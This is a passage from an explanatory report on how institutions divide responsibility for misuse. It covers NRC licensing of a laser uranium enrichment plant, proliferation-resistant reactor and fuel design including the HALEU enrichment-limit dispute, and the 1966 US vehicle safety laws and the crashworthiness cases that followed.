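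A licensing board rejected both requests in July. According to WKMS's *Ky. environmental group appealing petition to halt Global Laser Enrichment licensing process* (2026), the board ruled that the department's authority was irrelevant to any finding the NRC had to make. It also ruled that neither party had standing, the legal right to bring a challenge. McVicker had not given an address, and the council's member lived 17 miles from the site, more than three times the farthest distance at which the NRC had presumed an enrichment plant might affect someone. The council appealed.

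These rules would make it hard for anyone to raise proliferation at a hearing. A challenger must show a specific injury that the plant could plausibly cause, and according to the staff's filing, boards must reject general arguments about what policy should be. The spread of enrichment technology could endanger many people without giving any of them such a claim.

The NRC had also planned an uncontested hearing, which needs no opposing party, but canceled it in August. In its order, *Global Laser Enrichment, LLC (Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility)* (2026), the NRC reopened the contested case that the board had closed and counted it as the legally required hearing.

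The NRC issued the license on November 30, 2026, after a 16-month review that it described as twice as fast as earlier reviews of enrichment plants, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Licenses World's First Commercial Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Kentucky* (2026). The company has not yet made a final decision to invest.

### Whether anyone considered the whole problem

In the export cases, the NRC considered proliferation but not the safety of people abroad. In domestic licensing, it considers safety and plant security but does not separately assess whether the technology could help other countries build weapons. The NRC says the executive branch handles the rest.

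That is largely true for exports. The executive branch considered both proliferation and the site before it recommended the Philippine reactor, though it was too easily reassured about the site. Carter gave public reasons for sending fuel to Tarapur. The law required the executive branch to give its view in each case, whether or not officials took an interest.

Domestic licensing has no such requirement. The executive branch has the authority and the intelligence information to assess laser enrichment, and it may have done so in secret. The NRC says it consults other agencies regularly and would act on any new threat they identified. But no law required anyone to assemble the evidence before the NRC licensed the Wilmington plant in 2012 or the Paducah plant in 2026. The division-of-labor argument is weaker when the institution responsible for controlling use never has to decide.

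Congress could extend the export procedure to domestic enrichment plants, so that the NRC could not license one until the executive branch had reported on the proliferation risk. Companies would not have to judge that risk without the relevant intelligence information, and the NRC would not have to set foreign policy.

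## Proliferation resistance as an engineering property of reactors and fuel cycles

The physicists who petitioned the NRC wanted to know whether someone could easily alter an enrichment plant to divert nuclear material. Since 1946 engineers have tried to design nuclear systems that can't easily be altered or used in this way. If they succeeded completely, a government could sell a reactor to any country without later inspecting it, because nobody could use the reactor for weapons. Partial success also helps, but how much depends on who wants the material and what equipment they have.

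### Two definitions

Proliferation resistance is the degree to which a nuclear energy system impedes its host state from diverting nuclear material, producing it without declaring it, or misusing the technology "in order to acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices." *Proliferation Resistance* (Pilat, 2009) quotes this definition, the most widely accepted one, from an IAEA meeting in Como, Italy, in October 2002.

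The IAEA distinguishes intrinsic features, which come from a system's technical design, from extrinsic measures, which come from what states decide and undertake. Fuel that is hard to turn into a bomb is an intrinsic feature. Treaties, export controls and nuclear safeguards are extrinsic measures. A design feature that makes inspection easier, such as a clear line of sight for a camera, counts as intrinsic even though it does nothing until an inspector installs the camera.

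The IAEA's definition of proliferation resistance counts both intrinsic features and institutional measures, so a reactor becomes more resistant when its owner's government admits inspectors, even if the hardware stays the same. Some US researchers use the term only for intrinsic features, and Pilat, of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, observes that work on the subject has usually concentrated on those. The narrower definition is better for judging what engineers can achieve by themselves, since the IAEA's also includes what institutions contribute.

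Both definitions concern only the state that has the reactor. Specialists treat theft by terrorists or criminals separately, as a matter of physical protection. But a barrier that delays a government by a few months may stop a thief entirely.

### The hope of denaturing

As a physical barrier to bomb-making, the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946 proposed to "denature" uranium-235 and plutonium by mixing in other isotopes of the same element, which chemical methods can't separate. According to the report, the denatured material would still run a reactor, but nobody could make an effective bomb from it by any known method without first removing the denaturant. The report said a state could do that, but would need complex installations and considerable skill, though nothing on the scale of the wartime plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Denaturing was one reason the report classed some power reactors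 as "safe" activities.

Denaturing failed for plutonium because the mixture of isotopes still explodes. Fuel that stays in a power reactor for years builds up heavier plutonium isotopes, which make a weapon harder to design. But Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024, *Science*) cite a successful US test of this "reactor-grade" plutonium and a 1997 Department of Energy assessment. The department concluded that even a group using first-generation weapon technology could get a reliable explosion of a kiloton or more from it.

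The idea of denaturing has lasted better for uranium. Ordinary reactor fuel is in effect denatured uranium, since at least 95 percent of it is uranium-238. But denaturing has become easier to reverse. Centrifuges made enrichment possible in plants far smaller and harder to find than those of the 1940s, and A. Q. Khan's network spread centrifuge designs.

Governments looked again for a technical solution in the late 1970s, through an international study of fuel cycles and a parallel American one. The US Department of Energy sponsored another study in 2000. Pilat concludes that hope for such a solution has reappeared repeatedly "with little practical consequence."

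### How much of the work is already done

For a plant that turns a mass F of feed into a mass P of product and a mass W of waste, the standard formula for the effort in separative work units (SWU) is:

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

Here x is the fraction of uranium-235 in each stream, and masses are in kilograms. Suppose a plant starts with natural uranium, at 0.711 percent, leaves 0.3 percent in its waste and produces one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent, a typical level for weapons. The uranium-235 going in must equal the uranium-235 coming out, so the plant needs about 218 kilograms of feed and discards 217. The formula then gives 1.76 + (217.2 × 5.771) − (218.2 × 4.869), or about 193 SWU.

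If the operators stop enriching earlier, the same natural uranium yields more material at a lower enrichment. The table gives rounded figures for the amount at each level and the work still needed to turn it into that one kilogram.

| Uranium-235 content | Uranium on hand | Work already done | Work remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 | 193 SWU |
| 5% | 19 kg | 71% | 56 SWU |
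| 10% | 9.2 kg | 83% | 33 SWU |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 90% | 18 SWU |
| 90% | 1 kg | 100% | 0 |

Most of the enrichment work comes early because that is when the plant removes most of the unwanted uranium-238. By the time the fuel reaches 5 percent uranium-235, the plant has removed 199 of the original 218 kilograms.

A state with centrifuges that seized fresh fuel enriched to 5 percent would therefore have less than a third of the enrichment work left, although it would also have to turn the solid fuel back into gas. A state without centrifuges would first have to build or buy an enrichment plant, so it would need much more time than the remaining enrichment work alone would take. A state that makes its own reactor fuel would also have less than a third of the work left, since its centrifuges can keep enriching past 5 percent.

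Uranium fuel enriched to 5 percent is nearly useless to a thief, because it can't sustain an explosive chain reaction and a criminal or terrorist group has no realistic way to enrich it further. By contrast, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the expertise to make a crude device might be within reach of a group that obtained highly enriched uranium (20 percent and above). Low enrichment can thus protect almost completely against thieves, but for a state the enrichment level only changes the length of the path to a weapon.

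### Plutonium, radiation and reprocessing

Radiation is the strongest protection for the plutonium in used fuel. Someone who stood next to recently discharged fuel without shielding would soon receive a fatal dose, so a thief would need a heavy cask and lifting equipment. Specialists call such material "self-protecting." Radiation is less of an obstacle to a state with a nuclear program, which already has shielded casks and remote handling equipment or can build them. The protection also fades, because the isotopes that give off most of the radiation after the first few years have half-lives of about 30 years. After a century, roughly a tenth of their radiation remains, but nearly all the plutonium-239 is still there.

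The next barrier is chemical separation. Before anyone can use the plutonium, they must dissolve the fuel and extract the plutonium behind shielding. This is beyond most thieves, and a state would have to build a reprocessing plant or misuse one it already has. The isotopic mixture is a weaker barrier to both. A state can often get a more suitable mixture by unloading fuel early, before the heavier isotopes build up, though an inspector may notice the unusual schedule. A thief who steals already separated plutonium must accept whatever mixture it contains, but the 1997 assessment found that this mixture may still work in a weapon.

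Governments decide how much of this protection to keep. If they leave used fuel intact, its radiation and the need to separate the plutonium chemically both protect against misuse. Conventional reprocessing removes both barriers. Supporters of the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, an American program of the 2000s, favored a compromise that would leave the plutonium mixed with other heavy elements and perhaps some radioactive waste. Pilat grants that this might make theft harder, but most states could finish the separation themselves. The extra radiation would also interfere with measurements and make it harder for inspectors to account for the plutonium, which could weaken the controls on states.

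Avoiding reprocessing has its own drawback. Reactors that use fuel only once need a steady supply of enriched uranium, and a world with many more of them would need more enrichment plants. Because secret centrifuge plants are hard to detect, some specialists have questioned whether this fuel cycle is more resistant to proliferation. Current American policy is less cautious about plutonium. Kovac (2026), in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*, reported experts' warnings that the plan was risky. That plutonium has already been separated and is weapons grade, so it lacks all three barriers.

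### Scoring a design against an adversary

The best-developed attempt to measure these barriers comes from the Generation IV International Forum, through which governments cooperate on advanced reactors. The National Research Council's *Proliferation Risk in Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2011) summarizes a workshop where Robert Bari, a physicist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, explained the method. It adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which reactor engineers have used since the 1970s to trace how equipment failures could lead to an accident.

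Analysts begin with threats. A state might divert declared material, misuse a declared plant, build a secret one, or openly break its commitments and race for a bomb ("breakout"). They then divide the nuclear system into its facilities, materials and transport links, note where inspectors measure and watch, and look for pathways that a state could follow. Finally they judge each pathway on six measures:

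- technical difficulty
- cost
- time
- type of fissile material obtained
- probability of detection
- efficiency of the resources spent on detection

Suppose the threat is a state that removes used fuel from a declared reactor and extracts its plutonium at a secret plant. Analysts would examine the storage pool, the crane, the cameras and the route out of the building, then add the secret plant as a link outside the system. The need for shielding and chemical processing would make the task technically harder, and because fuel assemblies can be counted, their removal would be easier to detect. If the reactor used thousands of small fuel pebbles instead, counting would be harder, and the detection score might fall even if the pebbles were harder to reprocess.

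The method stops short of predicting whether a state will seek weapons. William Charlton, a nuclear engineer at Texas A&M University, described to the workshop a broader quantity, proliferation risk, which adds up three factors over every pathway n:

Risk = Σ Lₙ × Pₙ × Cₙ

L is the probability per unit of time that a state tries the pathway, P is the probability that it succeeds without timely detection, and C is the consequence. Proliferation resistance mainly affects P. Engineers can assess P to some extent, but L depends on a government's fears and ambitions, and C depends on how its neighbors respond.

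Even P is hard to estimate. Engineers can estimate how often pumps fail because the failures aren't deliberate and there are records of many thousands of pumps. But few states have ever built nuclear weapons, mostly in secret, and a state that wants them looks for the pathway that the analysts missed. Bari reported that comparative studies had found no simple answers about which systems were most resistant. Their clearest conclusion was that it matters a great deal how easily inspectors can monitor a system, so resistance depends partly on the institution that does the inspecting.

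### Engineers and policy makers

The workshop put policy makers on one panel and technical experts on another, and the two groups had worked largely apart. Charlton warned that none of the methods would easily answer many of the policy makers' questions. Engineers had developed the methods mainly to understand nuclear energy systems. Most did not account for an adversary's motives and inventiveness, and few had helped anyone judge what would happen if a particular technology went to a particular country. Christopher Way of Cornell University told the workshop that political scientists had studied why states want nuclear weapons, but had no significant research program on how the choice of fuel cycle affects the outcome. Bari wanted policy makers to help frame the question before engineers began their analysis.

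In a 2013 study for the Department of Energy, a National Academies committee found that officials routinely used technical advice on proliferation, but it usually came from teams assembled for one case, often working with intelligence agencies. Officials had rarely used the standardized scoring methods, which had not revealed any proliferation problems that specialists didn't already know about. Some officials also disliked reducing a complex judgment to a single number and feared that the result would bind them.

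The committee also criticized the scoring. Analysts often gathered expert opinions poorly or without documenting how, and they didn't test how much the results depended on uncertain inputs. The committee recommended better practice but no new or larger research program on the methods. It concluded that greater resistance raises barriers that "a highly motivated, technically capable state will be able to overcome."

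These findings weaken the case for scoring proliferation resistance more than the case for designing for it. Officials deciding whether to sell a reactor to a particular government need information about that government, which a score for the reactor doesn't provide. An engineer choosing between two layouts may still learn something useful from working through the pathways.

### Research reactors

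The largest practical test of proliferation resistance by design has been the conversion of research reactors to uranium enriched to just under 20 percent. Many of them originally ran on highly enriched uranium, often in universities and institutes with much lighter security than a weapons site. Engineers usually have to pack more uranium into each piece of the new fuel so that it holds enough uranium-235 to keep the reactor useful.

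After Kyoto University in Japan converted two reactor cores to low-enriched uranium at its critical assembly, a facility for low-power experiments, the US Department of Energy counted the facility as the 111th reactor worldwide, and the eighth in Japan, that its program had converted or verified as shut down. The total shows that the program has greatly reduced the number of places where a thief could find weapons-usable uranium. It is weaker evidence that reactors can work on the new fuel, because it includes reactors that closed.

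Closing a reactor doesn't remove its fuel either. Venezuela's RV-1 reactor shut down in the early 1990s, but about 13.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium remained there until an international team removed it, according to Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026). The team included staff from the Venezuelan institute that owned the reactor, the IAEA and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that runs both weapons programs and nonproliferation work. Both conversions and removals required governments to agree, pay and take the old fuel somewhere safe.

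Conversion also relied on the assumption that uranium enriched to just below 20 percent is safe enough. Few people disputed this for the small amounts in a research reactor.

### The dispute over high-assay fuel

High-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, is uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent (some specialists set the lower limit at 10). Many new reactor designs need it because they are very small and lose many neutrons, or because they use fast neutrons. In June 2024 Kemp and colleagues argued that the legal threshold of 20 percent is too high. They estimated that a state or group could make a practical weapon with uranium enriched above about 12 percent, and that a single power reactor might contain enough.

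Kemp and colleagues base their case partly on the history of the 20 percent limit. In 1954, when the United States was about to export research reactors, Los Alamos studied whether uranium at different enrichments could be used in weapons. The AEC concluded from that work that uranium below 10 percent was unusable in any quantity, but that uranium between 10 and 20 percent could be used if there was enough of it. It therefore allowed exports up to 20 percent only in small quantities. Later American security rules exempted any quantity below 20 percent. The reasons for that exemption remain classified, but Kemp and colleagues suggest that regulators saw little danger because only research reactors used the material, and in small amounts. The new power reactors would need hundreds or thousands of kilograms each.

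Kemp and colleagues asked the weapons laboratories for a new study, with independent review because the Department of Energy was also funding the fuel. They expected the study to support an enrichment limit of 10 to 12 percent for power reactors. Failing that, they wanted operators to protect large quantities of the fuel as "Category I" material, which requires guards to prevent theft. The present Category II rules are meant to detect a theft early.

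The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional association, replied that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It argued that existing nuclear safeguards worked, that making a weapon from the fuel would be extremely difficult, and that the United States should not change an international standard on its own. It also objected that Kemp and colleagues had asked for a study while already announcing its result.

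Cosgrove and Read (2024) made a more detailed case against the limit in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*. They thought a study was reasonable, but disputed the weapon estimate and said that Kemp and colleagues had almost ignored the costs. The claim that a lower limit would have modest economic effects relied on a workshop about microreactors, which provides little evidence about other designs. A 12 percent limit would rule out uranium-fueled fast reactors, and their builders might use plutonium instead. It would also rule out some small reactors that use TRISO fuel, which consists of tiny uranium particles coated in layers that withstand extreme temperatures in an accident.

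The TRISO example matters for the division-of-labor argument because designers who choose that fuel partly for its technical safety may also need a higher enrichment level, which makes use governance harder. Someone has to weigh a smaller chance of an accident against a possibly larger chance of a weapon, and a safety engineer has no special authority to make that judgment.

The society's 60-year record doesn't resolve the central point about quantity. As Kemp, Lyman and Frank von Hippel replied in a January 2025 letter, quoted in Maize's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons*, the current standards date from a time when HALEU was used only in small amounts. But Kemp and colleagues assumed more about the right limit than their public evidence could support, and the information that might settle the matter is classified.

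For a state with centrifuges, lowering the enrichment limit from 20 percent to 10 would reduce the share of the enrichment work already done toward weapons-grade uranium only from 90 to 83 percent. The limit would matter much more if Kemp and colleagues are right that someone could use HALEU in a weapon without enriching it further, because a state without centrifuges, or even a thief, would then no longer face the main barrier. Category I guards might stop a thief, but they would not stop the state because they would work for it.

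In January 2025 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, said the agency was finalizing plans to commission a National Academies study (NNSA, 2025). She named reactor type, enrichment level, fuel quantity and fuel form as the factors that mattered. The administration changed later that month. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025) still argued that nobody had adequately considered the effects of the new fuel on terrorism and proliferation.

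Construction went ahead before the question was answered. In February 2026 the NRC licensed a HALEU fuel factory in Tennessee, its first Category II fuel-fabrication license (Department of Energy, *TRISO-X Receives NRC Special Nuclear Material License for Advanced Fuel Fabrication Facility*, 2026). In March it approved construction of TerraPower's Natrium reactor in Wyoming (Department of Energy, *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor*, 2026). Lyman told Maize that Natrium's fuel would average 18.5 percent enrichment.

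The government is also paying for the supply. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Expand Uranium Enrichment* (2026) reports $2.7 billion in enrichment contracts, of which $1.8 billion went to two companies for HALEU. One of them, General Matter, has begun preparing a site for HALEU production before obtaining authorization. According to a June 2026 Carnegie Endowment report that the association cites, regulators were still developing the rules for producing, transporting and using the fuel commercially.

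### Time and someone to use it

Design alone can provide much of the protection against thieves, because a group that steals fuel enriched to 5 percent gains almost nothing, even if it is never caught. Against states, design mostly adds time, cost and visible activity, which help only if somebody is watching and is prepared to act. Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent, which inspectors could not verify after the 2025 bombing, shows the limit of design. By the formula above, about 98 percent of the enrichment work needed to reach 90 percent is already done.

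Good design can give inspectors more time and make their work easier, but it also needs institutions to keep it in place. No physical law requires a company to choose fuel enriched to 5 percent over 19.75 percent. Governments set the 20 percent threshold, paid for reactor conversions and persuaded owners to accept them. Technical barriers also create a political difficulty, according to Pilat, because they hinder less advanced states most. Those states may regard the barriers as discrimination, while advanced states may see no reason to accept restrictions that would hardly slow them down.

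The institutions that preserve these barriers may also want the industry to grow. According to NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026), the American nonproliferation office helps companies build proliferation resistance into their designs. It also dilutes surplus weapons uranium into HALEU for industry and lists accelerating the commercial nuclear business as one of its tasks.

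## From blaming drivers to crashworthy cars: the US laws of 1966

Nuclear engineers designed with misuse in mind as early as 1946. American car manufacturers took longer, partly because they and many road safety officials saw crashes as a problem of drivers and roads. In 1966 Congress passed two laws that made car design a federal concern as well. The laws were based on the idea that a car should protect people in a crash whoever caused it, a quality now called crashworthiness.

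### The nut behind the wheel

According to *A Moment in Time*, Weingroff's (2021) history for the Federal Highway Administration, the car industry supported better roads and more skillful driving while making cars bigger, more powerful and faster. Safety advocates often called the driver the "nut behind the wheel." Ford advertised safety features in 1956. The model sold poorly and manufacturers dropped safety from their sales pitches, although one model's sales are weak evidence of what buyers wanted.

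Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later an assistant secretary of labor, argued in his 1959 article "Epidemic on the Highways" that engineers already knew how to make vehicles safer. In 1964 he hired the lawyer Ralph Nader as a part-time consultant. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), Nader accused the car and insurance industries of financing safety groups, including the National Safety Council, as a cheap alternative to building safer vehicles.

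That was an opponent's accusation, and the groups' advice about careful driving could be sound whoever paid for it. Drivers do cause crashes. In 2019 a drunk driver was involved in 28 percent of US traffic deaths, according to *Safer Vehicles and Highways* (2021), a report from Nader's own organization, the Center for Study of Responsive Law. Nader told a Senate committee that even people who drive drunk or look out of the window should have a "second line of defense," and so should the people they hit. Nader argued that a crashworthy car would provide this defense for years, while nobody could make all drivers behave perfectly all the time. Nader also cited government research finding that most crashes involved normally responsible drivers working near the limits of their ability.

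### Injury as a transfer of energy

William Haddon, a physician trained in public health, made the argument more systematic. He treated an injury as damage that occurs when more energy reaches the body than it can withstand. A driver's mistake may cause a crash, but the injury depends on how the energy reaches the body, which engineers can change.

The evidence went back to Hugh De Haven, who had survived a serious plane crash as a pilot in the First World War and wanted to know why others died in milder ones. In 1942 he published a study of people who had survived falls of up to 150 feet. Haddon's paper *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, written about a year after the 1966 laws, credits this work with showing that people could survive most of the road impacts that were then killing them "if properly packaged."

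The physics is simple. If a body slows evenly from speed v to rest over a distance d, its deceleration is:

a = v² / 2d

Suppose a car hits a wall at 50 km/h. A belted driver slows down as the front of the car crumples and the belt stretches, and so might stop over 0.6 meters. The deceleration is then about 16 g (16 times the acceleration of gravity). An unbelted driver keeps moving at nearly 50 km/h until they hit something inside the car. If they hit a hard dashboard that gives by only 0.05 meters, the deceleration is about 197 g.

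Both drivers lose the same energy. For someone who weighs 75 kilograms, it is about 7,200 joules, the same as in a fall of nearly 10 meters. But the average force on the belted driver is one-twelfth as large, and the belt spreads it over stronger parts of the body.

In this formula, speed limits reduce v, while a crumpling front or a seat belt increases d. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h before the impact would cut the deceleration by 36 percent. To get the same reduction at 50 km/h, an engineer would have to lengthen the stopping distance from 0.6 to 0.94 meters.

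Haddon divided a crash into the periods before, during and after the impact. The National Academies describe the table, now known as the Haddon matrix, that sets these periods against human, vehicle, environmental and socioeconomic factors. Here is a simplified version for an imaginary collision, in which a car leaves a wet curve at night and hits a utility pole:

| | Person | Vehicle | Surroundings |
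|---|---|---|---|
| Before | The driver has been drinking | The tires are worn | The curve has no warning sign |
| During | The driver is not wearing a belt | The steering column does not collapse | The pole is rigid and close to the road |
| After | The driver is too badly hurt to get out | The fuel tank leaks | The ambulance crew has little training |

In their report, the police would probably blame the drinking, and that would be fair. But a collapsing steering column or a pole that breaks away might have saved the driver without preventing the drinking. The table separates who was at fault from what would have prevented the death.

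Haddon also answered the objection that crashes were too rare to design for. He estimated that at least one car in five was at some time in a crash in which someone was injured by hitting the car's interior, and that about one vehicle in thirty hit a pedestrian hard enough to injure or kill.

### Two laws signed on the same day

General Motors unintentionally helped the legislation pass. It had hired private detectives to find material that would discredit Nader, and its president had to apologize at a televised Senate hearing in March 1966. The Senate passed the vehicle bill 76 to 0 in June, and President Johnson signed it and a companion bill on September 9.

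The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act required federal standards for new vehicles. According to Olmstead's *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*, the standards had to be practical and objective, and had to address both the unreasonable risk of accidents arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance and the unreasonable risk of death or injury "in the event accidents do occur." The second requirement made crashworthiness a matter of federal law.

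Regulators had until January 31, 1967 to issue the first standards and had to base them on existing ones, such as those of the Society of Automotive Engineers. They issued twenty for passenger cars, which covered seat belts, impact-absorbing steering columns, padded dashboards, safety glass and dual braking systems. Carmakers faced penalties of $1,000 per violation, up to $400,000 for a related series, which were small amounts for companies of their size.

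The act's recall powers were also weaker at first. The government could declare that a vehicle had a safety defect and make the manufacturer notify owners, but it couldn't make the manufacturer pay for the repair. Manufacturers promised Congress in 1969 that they would pay. They broke the promise in 1971 and again in 1972, and in 1974 Congress required free repairs.

The Highway Safety Act offered states money for safety programs and set up federal standards that those programs had to meet. Haddon's list of early subjects includes driver licensing, periodic examination of drivers, alcohol-testing laws, motorcycle helmets and emergency medical services.

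Roughly, the vehicle act covered the middle column of Haddon's table and the Highway Safety Act covered the other two. But Johnson put Haddon in charge of both programs, and the two offices soon merged into one bureau, the forerunner of NHTSA.

Seat belts show why that helped. The vehicle act could require belts in every new car, but getting people to wear them fell largely to the states. An exception was a short-lived federal attempt in 1974 to stop cars from starting until people buckled up.

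### Whether manufacturers had to design for crashes

Federal standards set minimum safety requirements, and the vehicle act did not compensate crash victims. To win damages, a victim had to persuade a court that the manufacturer had any duty to consider crashes when designing the car.

In *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), the family of Roy Evans argued that he had died because a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon had an X-shaped frame with no side rails. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them, with one judge dissenting. It held that a car's intended purpose did not include collisions, even though the manufacturer could foresee them. The majority wrote that requiring cars to be safe in collisions might be desirable, but that this was a job for the legislature.

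This was an argument for a division of labor in which manufacturers would make a car that worked and someone else would deal with what happened when people crashed it.

Two years later, another federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, rejected that reasoning in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). Erling Larsen had been driving a Chevrolet Corvair, the model that Nader's book singled out, when a head-on collision drove the steering shaft back into Larsen's head. Larsen claimed that the design had made the injuries worse, not that it had caused the crash. General Motors replied that it had "no duty whatsoever" to make a car safer to occupy during a collision.

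The judges called the company's idea of intended use "much too narrow and unrealistic," because manufacturers know that some cars on public roads will crash. A manufacturer therefore had to take reasonable care, within the limits of current engineering, to protect users from unreasonable risk in a collision. It did not have to build an accident-proof car. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the Corvair's steering was defective.

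*Larsen* prevailed. In 1977 the court that had decided *Evans* overruled that decision, according to Go Syfert's *Evans v. Gen. Motors Corp*, a record of later citations. Under *Larsen*, manufacturers had to foresee that people would sometimes drive badly and design cars accordingly, but they were not responsible for how people drove.

### How many lives the standards saved

Traffic deaths kept rising after 1966 and peaked in 1973 at about 55,600, or 4.1 per 100 million miles driven. By 2019 the rate had fallen to 1.10 and deaths to 36,096. Some of the delay was to be expected, since the standards applied only to new vehicles and older ones stayed on the road for years.

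The fall in the death rate doesn't show what the standards achieved. The rate fell by an average of about 2.8 percent a year from 1973 to 2019. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) puts the average decline from 1920 to 2010 at 3 percent a year, and there were no federal vehicle standards for more than four decades of that period. Roads, medicine, policing and driving habits were changing too. The paper also reports that the rate has not fallen since 2010 and has risen slightly since 2020.

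Federal researchers have tried to isolate the effect of vehicle technology. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane compared vehicles built just before a device was introduced with similar ones built just after, to estimate how much the device reduces the risk of death. A model then uses that estimate and the number of actual deaths to calculate how many lives the device saved. If a device cuts the risk of dying in a given crash by 45 percent and 1,000 people die despite having it, about 1,818 would have died without it, which gives an estimate of 818 lives saved.

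NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* adds up such estimates to a total of more than 860,000 deaths prevented from 1968 to 2019. About 40,000 of those were in 2019, which implies that traffic deaths that year would have been more than twice as high without the technology.

The law was responsible for only part of this total. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) separated technology that federal standards brought about from technology that manufacturers fitted voluntarily, and attributed 63 percent of the benefits to the standards. If the same share applies to lives saved, the standards saved about 540,000. The true figure could be higher, because manufacturers may have fitted some devices "voluntarily" when they expected a rule, or lower, because competition might eventually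 have spread some of the required devices.

The costs are unlikely to change this conclusion. Simons and colleagues estimate them at just over $1 trillion in 2019 dollars, including the extra fuel that heavier cars burn. They estimate the benefits at $17.3 trillion if the value people place on life and health is included, and $3.7 trillion if only avoided economic losses, such as medical bills and lost work, are counted.

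But some of the benefit attributed to vehicles in these estimates came from what drivers and states did. Simons and colleagues point out that belt use rose dramatically over the period, so seat belts, which had been in cars since the 1960s, began to save more people.

### Whether safer cars made drivers less careful

The figure of 818 lives in the example depends on the assumption that the same crashes would have happened without the device. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that they would not. A driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to avoid one, and may drive faster or pay less attention.

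In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), Peltzman describes how he tested the idea. His research assistant estimated what the death rate would have been without the 1966 regulations and compared it with the actual rate, but found no benefit. They concluded that the regulations had caused more accidents but made each one less harmful, so driver deaths stayed about the same. The theory implies that people outside the car are worse off, because they face the extra accidents without the extra protection. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, summarizes Peltzman as concluding that the regulations saved occupants' lives but that additional deaths among other people canceled out the gain.

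Later researchers mostly found a much smaller effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, saw some sign of riskier driving in national trends, but the protection from the safety devices appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offset.

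State belt laws are a better test of Peltzman's theory than national trends, because states adopted them in different years. National trends also reflect many other changes that happened at the same time. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belt use reduced deaths, though by significantly less than NHTSA assumed, and found no significant support for the theory.

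*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated that analysis and extended it to 2019. The study compared changes in death rates in states that adopted a law with changes elsewhere, allowing for lasting differences between states and for national shifts from year to year. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9 percent. Laws that police could enforce only after stopping a driver for something else had weaker and less certain effects.

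If belts made people drive dangerously, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen once the laws took effect. Anderson and colleagues found no such increase in most of their estimates. But when they gave populous states more weight, three of four estimates showed more deaths outside the car after a state moved from the weaker kind of law to the stronger.

Peltzman now calls the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" but stands by the theory, and says that critics dispute only the size of the effect. That is a reasonable summary, but the size determines how much the vehicle standards achieved. A full offset would mean they achieved almost nothing, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence from belt laws. A partial offset is still possible, and would mean that the federal estimate of lives saved is too high.

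Maheshri and Winston think the problem is more serious. Crash tests leave out the driver's behavior, and police crash reports leave out everyone who avoided a crash, so researchers who use the reports can't tell whether a device changed the chance of having one. This criticism applies to much of the evidence behind the 860,000 figure. It applies less to comparisons between states, which they regard as more credible but able to answer only a few questions. They go too far in dismissing crash research as useless for engineering, because a designer choosing between two steering columns needs to know which one injures the chest less, however fast people drive.

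### People outside the car

The early standards did much less for people a car might hit. Haddon asked readers to look at a parked car and consider what shape they would choose if they knew it was going to hit them. The fronts of vehicles injured or killed about a third of a million Americans a year, many at speeds low enough for a better shape to help. But the crash-protection standards Haddon listed in the same paper covered steering assemblies, belts, windshields, door locks, roads and motorcycle helmets, and none dealt with the front of the car.

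The courts had been no more help. In a 1963 case, a federal court in Texas held that Chrysler had no duty to design for an accident in which a child rode a bicycle into the protruding fins of a parked Dodge. The Eighth Circuit discussed that case in *Larsen*, where it described the manufacturer's duty as one to the car's user.

The buyer of a larger, heavier vehicle is also safer partly at the expense of people in other cars. Suppose a 2,400-kilogram vehicle and a 1,200-kilogram car, each traveling at 50 km/h, collide head-on and stay together. Because momentum is conserved, the heavier vehicle's speed changes by about 33 km/h and the lighter one's by about 67 km/h. If they had weighed the same, each one's speed would have changed by 50 km/h.

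A car's weight matters little to a pedestrian it hits, because any car is far heavier than a person. In the same simple model, a 1,200-kilogram car traveling at 50 km/h accelerates a 75-kilogram pedestrian to about 47 km/h, and doubling the car's weight raises that only to 48.5. The car's speed matters much more. So do the height of its front, which determines what part of the body it strikes, and how far the metal gives way.

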